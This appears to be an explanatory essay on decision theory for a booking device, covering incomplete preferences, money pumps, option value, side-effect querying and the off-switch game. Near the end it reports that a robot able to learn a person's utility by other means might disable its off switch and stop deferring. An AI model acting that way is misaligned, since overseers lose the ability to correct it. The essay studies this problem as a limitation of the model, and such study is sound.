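Gaps are easiest to see when more than one person is deciding. Suppose two people travelling together need one room, and one has a w of 0.3 and the other a w of 0.7.

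| Hotel | Utility to the first traveller | Utility to the second traveller |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 |
| B | 52.5 | 62.5 |
| C | 44 | 76 |
| D | 66 | 34 |

Both travellers prefer B to A, so A drops out. They disagree about every other pair of options, which leaves B, C and D as maximal. The software already has all the information about both travellers, but they still have no joint w. They might agree on one after a long talk, but the talk would have created it.

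### Maximising without a complete ranking

Sen distinguishes two standards of choice. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other available option, and maximal if no other available option is better. When preferences are complete, the same options meet both standards. For the two travellers, no hotel is optimal and three are maximal.

Sen illustrates the difference with Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks because it could not decide which was better. If the ass had no ranking of the haystacks, neither was optimal. But both were better than starving, so it should have eaten one of them instead of insisting on an optimal option.

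Aumann thought completeness the most questionable axiom of utility theory, even as a standard for rational people (*Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, 1962). Gustafsson retells one of his examples in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). Someone prefers tea to cocoa and cocoa to coffee, and has to choose between a cup of cocoa and a lottery that gives her either coffee or tea. She takes the lottery if coffee is very unlikely and the cocoa if coffee is very likely. Her preference changes somewhere in between, but there need not be an exact probability at which the two are equally good. There may be a range of probabilities over which she has no view about which is better.

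Aumann proved that such a person still has a one-way utility function. If she prefers x to y, x gets the higher number, and if she is indifferent, they get the same number, but a higher number does not imply that she prefers the option. Fixing w at 0.5 gives a function of this kind for a traveller whose w could be anything from 0 to 1. It scores C at 60 and B at 57.5, although she has no preference between them. A device that maximises the function will always book a maximal hotel, but its designers cannot infer her preferences from the scores.

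Juan Dubra and colleagues later recovered a two-way theorem by using a set of utility functions, a result Sauro also reports. Under their axioms, x is at least as good as y exactly when every function in the set gives x at least as high an expected utility as y. This set is the same kind of mathematical object as the set of candidate utilities, but here the whole set describes the person, and there is no correct member for an analyst to find.

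In the first part of *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986), Bewley applied the idea to people with imprecise beliefs, who have a set of probability distributions instead of one. His rule is that such a person keeps the status quo unless a change has a higher expected utility under every distribution in the set.

Suppose a ticket pays $100 if it rains on Saturday, and a risk-neutral person puts the probability of rain between 0.3 and 0.5. The ticket is worth between $30 and $50 to her, so she would buy one for less than $30 and sell one for more than $50, but do neither at prices in between. Someone with a single probability of 0.4 would buy at any price below $40 and sell at any price above it.

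The same rule applies when preferences are incomplete. If the software already holds a room in A, it keeps A, since none of the other three hotels is better for every w. It would switch to a new hotel that scored 55 on both criteria. If it holds no room, any of the four is better than the status quo, so the rule requires it to book one but doesn't determine which.

### Telling a gap from a tie

In a single choice, it hardly matters whether the traveller is indifferent between two hotels (a tie) or has no preference between them (a gap), because the software may book either one. Gustafsson points out that if all of someone's ties were relabelled as gaps and nothing else changed, her behaviour need not change either. The small improvement test gives the distinction practical content, since a slight improvement to one option always breaks a tie but may not close a gap.

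The test can also measure how wide a gap is. Suppose the traveller has no exact w, only a range from 0.4 to 0.6. Hotel D is worth between 42 and 58, and A is worth 50. If A improves by one point on both criteria, it is still inside D's range, so she still has no preference. A beats D under every w in that range only if it improves by more than 8 points on both criteria. If her w were exactly 0.5, one point would be enough.

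However, the test can wrongly indicate a gap in someone's preferences when they can't perceive small differences between options. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but who prefers three to one. She cares only about taste, so she is indifferent between one lump and two. Improving the one-lump cup to three lumps still doesn't make it better for her than the two-lump cup, so the test would indicate a gap that she doesn't have. The test should be more reliable for prices and travel times, which people can read off a page.

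It is unclear how common gaps are. In an experiment reported in *Ranges of Randomization*, subjects compared a sure sum with an even chance of $20 or nothing, and could ask for a random choice between the two. They typically did so at every sure sum from $5.30 to $12. A wide gap could explain this, since several extra dollars did not settle the comparison. Subjects may also have liked randomising itself, or had preferences that violate expected utility theory in some other way.

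Bouacida obtained less favourable results for the theory. His experiment recorded every option a subject would choose from each list, which makes indifference visible. Indifference was widespread, and allowing for incomplete preferences explained no more of the subjects' behaviour than the classical model did. A model with complete preferences, in which choices could also depend on the list, explained 96% of the observed choices. An analyst should therefore not assume that every hesitation reflects a gap in the person's preferences.

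### The same room at a higher price

Gaps cause more trouble when one choice follows another. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the trader, that leaves her with less than she could have kept for free. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested one for gaps in 1997. In the hotel example, it works like this:

1. The software holds a room in A.
2. Somebody offers D in exchange. The traveller has no preference between A and D, so the software may accept, and does.
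3. Somebody then offers A back for a small fee, which lowers its price score from 50 to 49. She has no preference between D and this dearer A either, so the software accepts again.

She now has her original room at a higher price. If she had been indifferent between A and D, the software would not have made the last trade, because D would have been better than the more expensive A. The pump works only if the gap between A and D remains when A's price rises slightly.

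The software could have avoided this loss, since refusing either trade would not have gone against her preferences. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the AI safety literature, proposes never choosing an option that is worse than one already turned down. Under this rule, once the software has given up A, it cannot take the more expensive A, so it keeps D.

The essay proves that the rule never makes the software act against the traveller's preferences if her strict preferences are transitive and the software knows all the coming offers and works backwards from them. Suppose the software turned down a, and the rule now forbids b, which is worse than a, and leaves only c. If c were worse than b, it would also be worse than a. Everything ahead would then have been worse than a, and software that looked ahead would have taken a.

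The proof fails without advance knowledge. Suppose the software swaps A for D, and D then cancels the booking. The only rooms left are the more expensive A and one in a hotel that scores 20 on both criteria. Both are worse than the room the software gave up, so the rule excludes both, but the traveller still needs a room. The sensible fix is to apply her preferences first and use the rule only to choose among the options they leave open. The software then books the more expensive A.

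### What the device has to remember

A device that follows this rule must record the options it has turned down in enough detail to compare them with later offers. The name "Hotel A" is not enough if the hotel's price can change. The record can stay fairly short. If the device has turned down both x and z, and x is better than z, it can delete z, because anything worse than z is also worse than x.

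Every program that acts for the same person must also have access to the record. If one program swaps A for D and a second, without a record of that swap, trades D for the more expensive A, the money pump still works. The same happens if the software restarts between the two offers and loses its history.

Bewley's rule needs no such record, because a device that moves only to something definitely better never makes the first swap. But the rule can miss gains. Suppose the software holds a room in A and can swap it for one in D, and only someone with a room in D will then be offered A at a lower price. A device that considers each offer separately refuses D and keeps A at the old price. One that looks ahead should accept D, since it can then have either D or a cheaper A, and neither is worse than A at the old price.

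### Gustafsson's stronger pump

Gustafsson rejects the appeal to memory. At the last step of the pump, the original room is no longer available, so having given it up is a sunk cost. He thinks a rational agent should choose by her preferences among the options still open. He grants that the simple pump is a poor way to exploit anyone, because a cautious agent would refuse the first trade, which might lead to something worse than A and can't lead to anything better.

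He therefore designed a pump that uses the agent's caution against her. In hotel terms, the software starts with a room in A and knows in advance that it will face up to four offers:

| Offer | If the software accepts | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, one point dearer | Goes on to offer 2 |
| 2 | A, two points dearer | Goes on to offer 3 |
| 3 | D | Goes on to offer 4 |
| 4 | D, one point dearer | Keeps A |

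The software works backwards from the last offer. At offer 4, the traveller has no preference between A and the more expensive D, so the software might choose either. At offer 3, it can take D for certain, or go on and end up with A or the more expensive D. Going on might be worse and can't be better, so it would accept D. At offer 2, the choice is therefore between D and an A that costs two points more, and again it might choose either. Refusing offer 1 could therefore lead to D or to the A that costs two points more. D is no better than an A that costs one point more, and the A that costs two points more is worse, so the cautious software accepts offer 1 and pays a point for a room it already had.

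Gustafsson's argument that rationality requires complete preferences assumes that past offers have no bearing on the present choice, but under the memory rule they do. Software that reaches offer 4 has turned down D, so it can't take the more expensive D and keeps A. At offer 2, it has turned down the A that costs one point more, so it can't take the A that costs two points more. Refusing offer 1 can therefore lead only to D or to A at the original price, so the software refuses it and the pump fails.

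The dispute is about whether an option that is no longer available should count. Gustafsson's question is fair for a person halfway through the series, because nothing she can still do will bring the old room back. She can answer that she doesn't go against any of her preferences when she uses the past to settle a choice they leave open. The designers of a device have a better answer, because they pick the rule before the first offer, while every room is still available, and a rule with memory gives the traveller a better result.

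### Tossing a coin at every offer

*Randomization vs. Selection* (Danan, 2010) shows that systematically tossing a coin to choose between noncomparable options can lead to a chain of decisions that loses money. Deliberately selecting one of the options can avoid the loss. If the decision maker is instead indifferent between the options, randomising causes no loss.

A persistent dealer can bring about such a loss with the rooms in A and D. The software holds A, and the dealer offers D in exchange. The software tosses a coin to decide, and the dealer repeats the offer until the coin favours D, which takes two tosses on average. The dealer then offers A back for a $1 fee, repeating the offer until the software accepts, which takes another two tosses on average. The chance that the dealer still hasn't finished after ten tosses is about 1%. With unlimited offers the loss is practically certain,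 and the dealer can then start again.

If the traveller were indifferent between A and D, she would prefer D to A at $1 more. The software would therefore refuse the second trade without choosing at random, so the dealer could move her back and forth between equally good rooms but never collect the dollar.

Software that selected deliberately might always take the closer hotel when the traveller has no preference. It would accept D and then keep it. But its selections have to be consistent with one another. Software that deliberately took D and then the more expensive A would lose just as surely as software that tossed a coin. A single draw at the start, like the lottery that lowered the traveller's expected regret, is also safe if the software keeps the result instead of drawing again at each new offer.

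### Comparing lotteries for a user

Many options that a device compares are lotteries. Sauro describes a laboratory that wants to rent computing power whose price moves with the market. The provider publishes past prices, so each offer is a fixed configuration of hardware with a probability for each price. The laboratory's staff can state some preferences between packages of hardware at definite prices, and software has to work out which preferences between the lotteries follow from these.

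When preferences are complete, theorists can use any of several lists of axioms for this purpose, because all of them describe the same preferences. Sauro takes six such lists and replaces completeness with the weaker requirement that each lottery be at least as good as itself. Two of the six remain equivalent, while the others form a hierarchy in which stronger lists exclude preferences that weaker ones allow.

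One seemingly harmless axiom can rule out incomparable options. Under this axiom, if f is better than h and worse than g, then some lottery between g and h is exactly as good as f. Suppose a traveller says that a perfect hotel is better than both hotels A and D, and that a dreadful hotel is worse than both. Then A is exactly as good as some lottery between the perfect hotel and the dreadful one, and so is D. Any two such lotteries are comparable, because the one with the higher chance of the perfect hotel is better, so A and D must be comparable too.

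The axiom reintroduces a ranking that the traveller never gave. If she had told the software that she could not compare A and D, no preferences would fit both her statement and the axiom. Sauro shows that this conflict arises whenever one option is better than both of two incomparable options and another is worse than both, which is often the case.

Aumann's axioms avoid the conflict by replacing the troublesome axiom with a weaker form of continuity. Sauro proves that they are compatible with any statements a user makes about definite options, as long as those statements are consistent with each other. The axioms also include independence in both directions, so mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, never changes how the two compare. For example, if A and D are incomparable, then a 60% chance of A with D otherwise is incomparable to a 40% chance of A with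 D otherwise. The software could not draw this conclusion under the weakest list of axioms in the hierarchy.

To find out whether one lottery is better than another, the software can check whether moving probability from worse packages to better ones turns the second lottery into the first. In one of Sauro's examples, the user prefers lower prices and, at any given price, cares more about memory than storage. One offer has 8 GB of memory and 500 GB of storage. Its hourly price is $0.20 with probability 1/4, $0.40 with probability 1/2 and $0.60 with probability 1/4. Another has 16 GB of memory and 250 GB of storage, and costs $0.20 with probability 1/3 and $0.40 with probability 2/3. These moves turn the first offer into the second:

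| Probability moved | From 8 GB of memory at | To 16 GB of memory at |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| 1/4 | $0.60 | $0.40 |
| 1/12 | $0.40 | $0.20 |
| 5/12 | $0.40 | $0.40 |

Every move leads to a package that the user prefers, so the second offer is better. The software can infer this even though she has never compared 8 GB at $0.20 with 16 GB at $0.40. Under Aumann's axioms, the method finds every preference between lotteries that follows from her statements, and its running time grows with roughly the cube of the number of packages.

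These conclusions hold whether she has no preference in the missing comparisons or has one that nobody has elicited. The reason for the gaps in her record therefore doesn't matter when a program only discards inferior lotteries, but it does matter if the program has to declare two lotteries incomparable, since she might have a preference between them that nobody has asked about.

### Does a device need complete preferences?

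The simplest way to avoid all these difficulties is to fill the gaps in the traveller's preferences before the device starts. If its designers set w at 0.4, the software would book D, worth 58 points, and would not trade it for the more expensive A. The software would need no memory, and none of the kinds of money pump above would work against it. A fixed w between 0 and 1 respects every case of dominance, so it never makes the software act against a preference the traveller has.

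Completion also helps when choices accumulate. Suppose the traveller makes the trip twice and her scores add up. Booking A both times gives her 100 points on price and 100 on closeness. Booking C once and D once gives her 110 on each, which is better whatever her w is. But A is maximal on each trip, so a device that picked any maximal hotel could book A twice. A device with a fixed w would never do this, because A is not the best hotel for any w. The memory rule can also prevent it, but only if the device compares whole series of bookings instead of single bookings.

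Gustafsson argues that preferences can be complete even though nobody can form a view on every possible pair of options, which is the usual practical objection to completeness. A person can have complete preferences if she would arrive at a ranking whenever she compared two options, just as a calculator has a method for adding any two numbers without storing every sum. A device with a formula easily meets this standard. But its ranking comes from the formula, and the traveller might still arrive at none if she compared A and D herself.

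This matters when somebody uses the ranking for another purpose. If the software records that w is 0.4, a later program may infer that the traveller prefers D to A and pay extra on her behalf to get it. It may also stop asking her about such pairs when she is available again. If the software kept the whole range instead, a later program could detect that she had stated no preference between the two and bring the decision back to her.

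Gaps also give discretion to whoever fills them. If D pays the software's owner a commission, the owner can set w at 0.4 and always book D, and the traveller can't point to any preference that the booking violated. Leaving the gap open doesn't prevent this, because an owner who may book any maximal hotel can also pick D every time. It would help if the traveller approved the rule in advance, or if someone with no stake in the result set it.

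Some writers on AI safety argue that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will act as if they maximised expected utility, because theorems show that any other agent is liable to choose strategies that leave it worse off for no gain. According to *There are no coherence theorems*, no theorem shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes completeness and does not deal with exploitation. The complete class theorem, also often cited, does deal with inferior strategies, but it too assumes complete and transitive preferences. The remaining support comes from money-pump arguments, which rest on further assumptions, such as that agents will not use the memory rule.

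Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, suggested an exercise for doubters in a 2021 discussion that the essay quotes. The doubter takes an agent whose choices supposedly fit no utility function and works out how to pump money from it or offer it money that it would pass up. This is a good test of particular designs. The coin-tossing software can be pumped for money, and a device that follows Bewley's rule one offer at a time can be led to pass money up. But a device that looks ahead and remembers what it turned down can pass the tests described here and still have gaps in its preferences. Its designers may still prefer a fixed formula because it is easier to build and check.

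A device that must act needs a procedure that always ends in a choice, and its choices across a series must be consistent with one another. Designers can meet both requirements without pretending that the traveller has a complete ranking. For a single booking, they can fix a w to settle the choice, label it as their own tie-breaker, and record her actual statements separately.

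## Waiting, doing nothing and keeping options open

A device that must act does not always need to commit to one option immediately. Many hotels let guests cancel, so the software could reserve two rooms and let the traveller cancel one when she lands. It could also book nothing and leave her to find a room. Analysts in the decision-aiding tradition would welcome a delay because it lets the traveller take part in the decision again. People who calculate guarantees or averages would ask what is lost by waiting. Under Bewley's rule, the software would keep whatever it already holds until it found something better for every w.

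### Doing nothing has consequences too

A default is what happens if nobody makes a choice. If the software books no room, the traveller may find one at a hotel desk, or she may spend the night at the airport.

*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) compares two ways economists have treated inaction. In a model of investment by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, a firm that doesn't build a factory gets a net return of zero. In the environmental model, people who leave land undeveloped still get its benefits. Zero may be a fair figure for the firm, but it would leave out most of what is at stake with the land, as well as the traveller's night on a bench.

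A default is safe if its worst result is tolerable under every candidate utility and it doesn't close off better options. Keeping a cancellable room in A meets both conditions. Booking nothing on a busy night meets neither, because the other rooms will sell out while the software waits.

### What two reservations are worth

A menu is a set of options from which somebody will choose later. If the traveller already knew what she would want, a menu would be worth exactly as much to her as the best hotel on it. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people for whom this may not hold. They consider a menu at least as good as any smaller menu it contains, and they may strictly prefer two menus combined to either one alone. One explanation is that they are unsure of their future tastes. The usual formula is:

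value of menu M = Σ p(s) × (max over x in M of u(x, s))

Here s is a taste the person might turn out to have, and p(s) is its probability. In the hotel example, each s is a value of w.

With the uniform prior, reserving both C and D is worth 75.3 points on average, compared with 60 for C alone and 50 for D alone. Holding both is therefore better on average than booking C if the extra fee is equivalent to a loss of less than about 15 points. This assumes that the fee bothers the traveller equally whatever her w is, that she picks the better room when she lands, and that her preferences don't change on the way.

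D goes better with C than A or B does, even though it looks like a poor choice by itself. C and B average 65.7, and C and A average 65.6. D adds more because it suits the travellers whom C suits worst. Reserving B as well as C and D would add only about 0.01 points, so a third reservation would have to be almost free to be worth making.

The highest fee worth paying depends heavily on the rule the software follows:

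| Rule | Best single booking | Holding C and D, before the fee | Highest fee worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average utility | C, with 60 | 75.3 | 15.3 |
| Maximin | A, with at least 50 | At least 55 | 5 |
| Minimax regret | B, with regret of at most 45 | Regret of at most 0.9 | 44.1 |

Minimax regret supports a much higher fee because it depends on the case where a single booking goes most wrong. Maximin supports only a small fee because A already guarantees 50 points. If the fee is under 5 points, holding both C and D is also better than A for every w, so software that followed Bewley's rule would give up a room in A to hold both.

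A larger menu is not always better. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends Kreps's theory to people who sometimes prefer to commit themselves. A traveller trying to save money may know that she would take the closer room if she landed tired, so she might want the software to book C and leave her no choice.

Dekel and colleagues also show that, under their axioms, a person's ranking of menus determines, essentially uniquely, the set of future preferences she considers possible. In principle, designers could therefore find out what the traveller is unsure about by asking which sets of hotels she would like to keep open, but this would take far more questions than a single booking justifies.

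The figure of 75.3 also depends on her knowing her w when she lands. If she hasn't formed a preference between price and closeness by then, she may have two rooms and no ranking of them. Thinking about two real rooms might help her form a view, as the decision-aiding school would expect, but the formula can't measure that benefit.

### Delaying a step that nobody can undo

Cancelling a hotel booking is cheap, but some steps are very hard to reverse. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, considered this problem for projects that would permanently change the environment. In Fisher's simple version, people decide in each of two periods whether to preserve or develop a piece of land. Land developed in the first period stays developed in the second.

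value of waiting = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

value of developing now = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits in the first and second periods, with 0 for preserved land and 1 for developed land. E is the average over θ, which is whatever people don't know now but will learn before the second period.

An analyst who ignores the learning would assume that people have to make the second choice using today's averages. The amount this leaves out is called the quasi-option value:

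quasi-option value = E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

It is never negative, because people who have learned θ can still make the choice they would have made without it.

Suppose preserved land earns nothing and development would earn $10 million in the first period. In the second period, development will either earn $60 million or lose $40 million, with equal probability. Developing now is worth $20 million on average. People who wait will learn whether development would be profitable and can develop only if it would, so waiting is worth $30 million on average. Without that learning, waiting would be worth only $10 million. The quasi-option value is the $20 million difference, and it makes waiting better than developing now.

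Waiting isn't always right. If development earned more than $20 million in the first period, starting at once would be better. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the same rule for firms, which should invest only when deferring a project costs more than the information they expect to gain by waiting is worth.

The 15.3 points gained by reserving both hotels are also a quasi-option value. The software would gain the same amount from a query before take-off that revealed w exactly.

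According to the OECD, quasi-option value requires an opportunity to learn, as well as uncertainty and irreversibility. If neither the traveller nor the software will know any more when she lands, the second reservation is a waste of money. But the useful information doesn't have to be about her preferences. She might learn during the flight that her meeting has moved across town.

Sometimes waiting teaches people nothing because they can learn only by going ahead. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, shows that the case for caution can then disappear, using the release of genetically modified organisms as an example. Similarly, a traveller who has never stayed far from a meeting may have to book C once to find out how much she minds the journey.

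Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, report strong experimental support for Henry's prediction that someone who expects more information will take a less irreversible position today. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* shows that the prediction can fail when people are very reluctant to trade consumption now for consumption later (a low elasticity of intertemporal substitution). *A Non-Bayesian Approach to Decision-Making with Irreversibilities* uses maximin instead of averages and gets broadly similar results, but with important differences in the amounts. In the hotel example, for instance, maximin justifies a fee of 5 points and averaging a fee of 15.3.

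It is also hard to say which steps count as irreversible. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in one direction. A forum post, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, treats reversibility as a matter of degree and adds that delay can gradually reduce an action's benefits or remove the chance to take it. For example, a hotel might refund all of a booking until six o'clock, half until midnight and nothing after that. A device therefore needs information about what would be lost by reversing each step at each time, which a label of "reversible" doesn't include.

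### Plans that change only what the user has allowed

A device can also do damage while pursuing a clear goal. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, describe a robot that has to turn off a switch on the far side of a building. On the quickest route, it dirties a clean carpet. On two slower routes, it opens a door and moves a box that may contain something fragile. On the slowest route, it goes round the boxes but still has to open the door.

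The robot sorts the features of the building into three groups. It may change free features, it must not change locked ones, and it doesn't know whether the user would mind a change to the unknown ones. Zhang and colleagues have it treat unknown features as locked. A plan is then safe if it never changes anything that the user hasn't permitted. To find the best safe plan, the robot solves a linear programme:

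maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to x(s, a) = 0 in every state s where a locked or unknown feature has changed

Here r is the reward, and x(s, a) is the visitation frequency of action a in state s, as in the rover example. A further constraint keeps these frequencies consistent with how actions change the state.

The robot can ask for more permissions, but many features aren't worth asking about. It first works out the best plan if every unknown feature were free to change, which is to cross the carpet. If the carpet is locked, the best plan is to move the first box and open the door. It goes on supposing that more of the features these plans would change are locked, and finds four that matter: the carpet, two boxes and one door. The building has another box and another door, but the robot never asks about them because no best plan would change them. In this example, the method could skip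 11 of the 16 combinations of the four features.

If the robot may interrupt the user only once, to ask about one feature, it chooses its question by minimax regret. Suppose it already has a permitted detour that takes 20 minutes. The trip would take 4 minutes if the robot crossed the carpet, 7 if it opened the door and moved the first box, 8 if it opened the door and moved the second box, and 12 if it only opened the door.

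If the robot asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is locked and the door is free, and asking about the door would have saved 8 minutes. If it asks about the door, the worst case is the reverse, and asking about the carpet would have saved 16. Asking about either box could also lose the robot 16 minutes, because moving a box is no use without permission to open the door. The robot should therefore ask about the carpet.

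Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 small simulated grids, each with ten carpets in random places. It found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, in less time. A simpler method that added promising features one at a time did nearly as well when the robot could ask about very few features, but fell behind when there were more combinations of features to choose from.

Those tests always gave the robot at least one safe route at the start. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, consider a robot that has none. It asks about one feature at a time until it either has a safe plan or knows that none exists, in which case it stops and tells the user that it can't reach the goal safely.

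The best order of questions depends on which answers are likely. Suppose one route changes features 1 and 2, and another changes features 1 and 3. If the chance of permission is 50% for feature 1 and 60% for each of the others, the robot should ask about feature 1 first, because a refusal rules out both routes. It then needs 1.7 questions on average. If it instead starts with the route most likely to be safe, and with the feature on that route most likely to get permission, it needs 2.24. But if the chances are 90% for feature 1 and 10% for each of the others, a safe route is unlikely, and the robot can prove that there is none most quickly by starting with features 2 and 3. That takes 2.09 questions on average, compared with 2.71 when it starts with feature 1.

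Both papers assume that the user answers. If nobody does, the unknown features stay locked under the same rule, so the robot carries out a safe plan if it has one and otherwise stays where it is. Zhang and colleagues call staying put "trivially safe" but don't count it as a solution, because the robot has not reached its goal.

Even doing nothing is safe only under their assumption that nothing changes unless the robot changes it. If the switch controlled a heater that was scorching a curtain, a robot that waited for permission to cross the carpet would let the curtain burn. It would have caused no side effects, but the user would be worse off than with a dirty carpet. The rule suits a device whose inaction does little harm, such as a vacuum cleaner, but not one whose job is to prevent harm.

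Designers can prepare a device's surroundings so that it has to stop less often. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) calls this environment shaping and proposes it alongside learning from user feedback. For example, if a robot might push a box across a rug, somebody could roll up the rug before leaving the robot to work alone.

### The off-switch game

A device with a good plan may still do better to let a person check the plan first. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this choice as a game between a robot and a human who can switch it off. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, compared with the robot being off. It doesn't know U, but it aims to do what is best for her. It can act at once without asking her, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off.

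| Robot's move | If the human would let it act | If the human would switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose the action and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose there is a 70% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 30% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 4 on average and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows U and always decides correctly, proposing the action is worth 7, because she allows it only when it is good. In general, the advantage of waiting for such a person is:

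Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This has the same form as the quasi-option value, and it can't be negative either. It is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The robot then has a reason to leave its off switch working, even if nobody has ordered it to.

The advantage shrinks if the human makes mistakes. In the example, if she were wrong at a fixed rate of 30%, proposing the action would be worth no more than acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the milder assumption that people err less often when more is at stake. They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where a big red off switch would be irresponsible because the car has fairly good information about what it should do and the toddler doesn't.

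For a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they prove that:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

π(U) is the probability that the human lets the robot act, and π′(U) measures how quickly this rises as the action gets better. Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules what the robot would have done by itself. The first term grows when the robot is more uncertain and the human's decisions follow U more closely. The second is what her interventions would cost if they had nothing to do with U.

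Making the robot extremely uncertain would make it more likely to defer, but also bad at finding an action to propose. In the simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions about normally distributed beliefs and human error typically unrealistic. It works out the robot's best action for any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the choice depends on only five statistics.

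The main objection is that the robot may be able to learn about U in some other way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that it might then disable its off switch, gather the information and decide for itself. In the example, a robot that could discover whether U was 10 or −10 would get 7 without consulting anybody. Consulting a human who might make a mistake would only make the result worse. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference, a name that appears in the references of *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024).

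If the robot's candidate utilities include the true one, it has no need to consult the human once it has identified what she wants. If the true utility is missing, more evidence may only make the robot assign high probability to the wrong candidate and stop deferring when she could still have corrected it. The game therefore gives a good reason for a device to defer while it is uncertain, but it doesn't show that the device will stay correctable as it learns.

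### If the person may not reply

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human whose response has nothing to do with U. If she lets the robot act with probability p whatever the action is worth, proposing it is worth p × E[U] on average. This is never more than the robot can expect from the better of its other two options, acting at once and switching off. A person who can't be reached is an extreme case, because the result depends entirely on what the designers have told the robot to do if it hears nothing. Proposing an action then amounts to switching off if silence means "stop", and to acting late if it means "go ahead". The robot has no reason to defer in either case, however uncertain it is.

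Suppose instead that she replies with probability q, and decides correctly when she does. With the earlier figures, proposing the action is worth 7q on average if silence means "stop", which is better than acting at once only if q is above about 57%. If silence means "go ahead", proposing is worth 4 + 3q on average. This is better than acting at once, however small q is, as long as the delay reduces the value by less than 3q.

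"Go ahead" looks better here because the robot's estimate of U is favourable, but this can change if the estimate is too optimistic. Suppose the action really has a 60% chance of being harmful, and she replies half the time. The average is then 2 if silence means "stop" and 1 if it means "go ahead". "Stop" is the better instruction for an action that might do serious harm, provided that stopping is tolerable.

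Stopping is unacceptable if it leaves the traveller without a room, so the software needs a fallback among its reservations. It could hold C and D, and keep C if she hasn't replied by the cancellation deadline. The second reservation is then worth 15.3q points on average, where q is the chance that she replies in time. If q is 50%, the fee should be under about 7.7 points. If she can't reply and the software has no other way to learn more, it should pay no fee and book C.

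The worst-case guarantee is more fragile because it depends on her replying. If she doesn't reply and the software keeps C, she could lose up to 70 points as well as the fee. The software could hold B as a third reservation and fall back on it, but she might then lose 45 points plus the fee, which is worse than booking B at the start. Minimax regret therefore justifies a fee of up to 44 points to keep C and D open if she is certain to reply, but no fee if she might not.

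## Preferences that change during the process

Every calculation so far has assumed that w stays fixed from the traveller's last answer until she goes to bed, even where the software may not have known w or w may not have existed. In practice her preferences can change in at least four ways, and each undermines a different guarantee.

| What happens | Example | What it undermines |
|---|---|---|
| Her preferences drift between instruction and action | She lands tired and cares more about closeness | A guarantee worked out from her recorded answers |
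| She revises her view while answering questions | Comparing real hotels makes her rethink her budget | The assumption that every answer narrows down the same w |
| The device changes her preferences | The software persuades her that long journeys don't matter | Her later satisfaction as evidence of a good choice |
| The chosen option changes her preferences | A week in a distant hotel gets her used to the journey | The comparison of all the options under one w |

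### Drift between instruction and action

Suppose the traveller says before take-off that her w is 0.6, and the software books C, the best hotel for her at that value. By the time she lands, her w has fallen to 0.3.

| Hotel | Utility at w = 0.6 | Utility at w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 |
| B | 60 | 52.5 |
| C | 68 | 44 |
| D | 42 | 66 |

C is now 22 points worse for her than D. If the software had booked B, she would have lost 13.5 points. Small changes in w would have done no harm, because C stays the best hotel until w falls below about 0.455, where B overtakes it.

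The possible loss depends on how differently the hotels respond to w. Let s be the amount an option's utility rises as w goes from 0 to 1, which is 0 for A, 25 for B, 80 for C and −80 for D. Let x be the best option at the stated weight w₀, and y any rival. If the weight at the time of action is w₁, then:

u(y, w₁) − u(x, w₁) = [u(y, w₀) − u(x, w₀)] + (s_y − s_x)(w₁ − w₀)

The part in square brackets can't be positive, because x was the best option at w₀. It follows that:

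regret of x ≤ (max over y of |s_y − s_x|) × |w₁ − w₀|

Regret therefore grows at most in proportion to the drift. The rate for C is 160 points per unit of w, because C and D respond to w in opposite directions, so a drift of 0.3 can cause at most 48 points of regret. The actual regret was only 22 points because C started 26 points ahead of D. If all the options responded to w in the same way, drift would cause no regret.

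Designers who can put a limit on the drift can compare the hotels over the range of w that remains possible:

| Largest possible drift from 0.6 | Range of w | Maximum regret of C | Maximum regret of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0 | 13.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 6 | 19 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 22 | 24.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 to 1 | 38 | 30 |
| No limit | 0 to 1 | 70 | 45 |

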